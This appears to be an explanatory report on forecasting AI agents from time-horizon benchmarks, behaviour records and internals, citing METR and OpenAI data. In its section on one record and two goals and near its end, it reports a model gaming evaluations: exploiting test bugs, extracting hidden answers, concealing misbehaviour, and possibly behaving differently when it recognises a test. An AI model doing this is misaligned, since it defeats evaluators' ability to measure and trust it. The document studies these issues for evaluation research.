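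Suppose an agent has a horizon of two hours, and its odds of success halve whenever a task takes twice as long.

| Time a person needs | Agent's chance of success |
|---|---|
| 2 minutes | 98% |
| 30 minutes | 80% |
| 2 hours | 50% |
| 8 hours | 20% |
| 32 hours | 6% |

Predicting that the agent will do what the instruction asks works very well for the two-minute task but no better than a coin toss for the two-hour one. At 32 hours, a forecaster can confidently predict failure, but from the agent's record rather than its goal. METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025) reported that models at the time almost always succeeded on the shortest tasks. It attributed their trouble with longer tasks more to difficulty stringing actions together than to a lack of skill at single steps.

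Random slips along the way don't explain all of GPT-5's failures. If they did, it would have a similar chance of success on every task of a given length. GPT-5's horizon is about 2 hours and 17 minutes. On tasks that take a person between 90 minutes and three hours, it succeeded in all six runs on about a third, failed in all six on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. If each run had a 50% chance of success, it would have succeeded in all six on only one task in 64.

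A forecaster who knows only the horizon and gives each of these tasks a 50% chance of success has a log loss of 0.69 nats per run. A forecaster who has seen earlier runs of the same tasks has almost no loss on the first two groups and up to 0.69 on the third, or about 0.23 on average. A record of behaviour could therefore remove up to two-thirds of the loss. The actual reduction is smaller, because a task with a 90% chance of success would still produce six successes in a row about half the time.

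How long a task takes people is also an imperfect measure of how hard it is for AI systems. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) re-analysed the results of 26 AI systems on 228 tasks and found that tasks that take people 2 minutes were nearly as hard for the systems as tasks that take 30 minutes. Raising a time horizon from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

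The horizons give even less guidance about high reliability. METR (2026) explains that two numbers determine the whole fitted curve, so better results on tasks that a model rarely completes can lower its estimated 80% horizon. METR doesn't report a 99% horizon, which would require many more tasks, all very short.

### One record, two goals

A time horizon also depends on what counts as success. In June 2026, METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and detected cheating at a higher rate than in any other public model it had tested with the same agent software. Cheating here means exploiting a bug in the test environment or using a strategy that the task forbids. In one task, the model's trial submissions contained hidden code that revealed the tests it would have to pass. In another, the model extracted hidden source code that gave the expected answer.

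| Treatment of cheating | Estimated 50% horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failure | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as success | over 270 hours | not given |

METR considers none of these figures robust, and its tasks can't reliably measure horizons above 16 hours. The gap between the first and last rows is still informative, because the first estimates how well the model achieves the goal "solve the task within the rules" and the last how well it achieves the goal "pass the tests". Both estimates come from the same runs, but they differ by a factor of more than 20.

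When the model can solve a task honestly, both goals predict that the tests will pass, just as two goals predicted the CoinRun agent's behaviour equally well while the coin stayed at the end of the level. Their predictions differ when the honest solution is hard and a loophole exists. Excluding runs with cheating discards this evidence, and METR found that doing so also left no data for several of the most informative long tasks.

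Which row to use depends on the forecast. Someone who wants working software should count cheating as failure, and someone predicting a test score should count it as success. Neither row shows that the model has one fixed goal. METR thinks prompts and the exact wording of instructions can also affect how often a model cheats. Testers could learn more by running each task with and without the loophole, and by varying the instructions.

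Hägele and colleagues set aside cases like this cheating, where the score differs from what people want. In such cases, a model that gets better at raising the score may become easier to predict from the goal "pass the tests" and harder to predict from its instructions.

### Longer horizons and messier work

METR's estimates have since risen. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) gives METR's latest results, published on 20 November 2026. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), citing The Information, reports that recent models such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can complete tasks that take a person about a working week. The length of task that models can complete is said to double about every 3.6 months. Both figures are second-hand.

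The same update included tasks without an automatic check. *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026), a summary of an MIT Technology Review article, reports that METR asked models to design new tests of AI systems and that its staff judged none of the tests useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

Agents perform worse in real work than their benchmark horizons suggest. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that in October its agents completed 46% of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. For tasks of four to eight hours, the share rose from 13% to 35%. Naam argues from such data in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that benchmark horizons badly overstate what AI can do in real research, because benchmarks favour tasks that a computer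 can mark.

The two sets of numbers measure different things, so they don't contradict each other. METR's tasks are self-contained, and the people it times start with no background on the project. METR describes these tasks as much "cleaner" than real work and has found that agents do substantially worse when people judge the whole result. Naam's criticism applies most strongly to using a benchmark horizon to forecast an agent's success at an ordinary job.

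In OpenAI's data, the kind of work also seems to matter more than its length. Agents succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs, 35% that involved launching them, and 25% that involved writing code to run and serve models. Doubling the length of a task reduced success only from 46% to 35%. The kinds of work may differ in typical length, which would explain some of the spread.

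The trend in horizons looks more robust than any single value. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) re-analysed the data while allowing for uncertainty in how long the tasks take people. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation. But accounting for people's failed attempts raised the horizons by 28 to 47%, and a systematic error as large as the differences between people would raise or lower them by a factor of 2.3.

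### Goals, records and internals compared

For short tasks with a clear measure of success, the assigned goal already predicts an agent's behaviour well, without any data about that agent. On the 7 by 7 grids, the goal accounted for all but 3% of moves.

Near the limit of an agent's ability, a record of its past behaviour is a better predictor than its goal. Repeated runs show which two-hour tasks GPT-5 always fails, and other tests show that an agent drifts towards useless keys or takes too few measurements. Such records take many runs to build, and they may not apply to ordinary use. METR observed that GPT-5.6 Sol often reasoned about the test environment, and a model that recognises a test may behave differently outside it.

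The evidence for forecasting agents from their internals is weaker. In the maze study, the decoded map predicted the agent's moves less accurately than the true grid did. Probes may improve, and they did help explain mistakes afterwards, as did the study of the taxi network's internals. But the small networks that drew balls from urns were predictable without examining their weights, so access to a system's internals isn't always worth the effort.

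Rajcic and Søgaard object that anyone who probes a network for goals has to assume what its internal states mean. Arghal and colleagues partly avoid this problem by decoding positions, which they can check against the real grid. But their method still assumes the goal, because it works out the best moves for reaching the goal square. If the agent were heading for a key instead, a perfect map of its beliefs would make that easier to notice but would not reveal it directly.

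Besides a model's behaviour and internals, we can study its written reasoning, which can reveal a plan to exploit a test before the model carries it out. Neither the assigned goal nor a record of final answers can do that. Written reasoning isn't always a true account of how the model reached its answer, as Claude's explanation of its arithmetic showed. OpenAI gave METR access to GPT-5.6 Sol's unedited reasoning, and METR approves of the company's decision not to train the model on how that reasoning looks, since such training could teach it to hide its intentions.

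METR found it reassuring that GPT-5.6 Sol's cheating and its attempts to conceal misbehaviour were easy to detect. If later models showed much less of either, METR says it could become more worried, because they might have learned to avoid detection. A clean record would then fit both a model that follows its instructions and one that breaks them and hides it. METR says it can't tell which through testing before release, because that would require deep access to internal systems.
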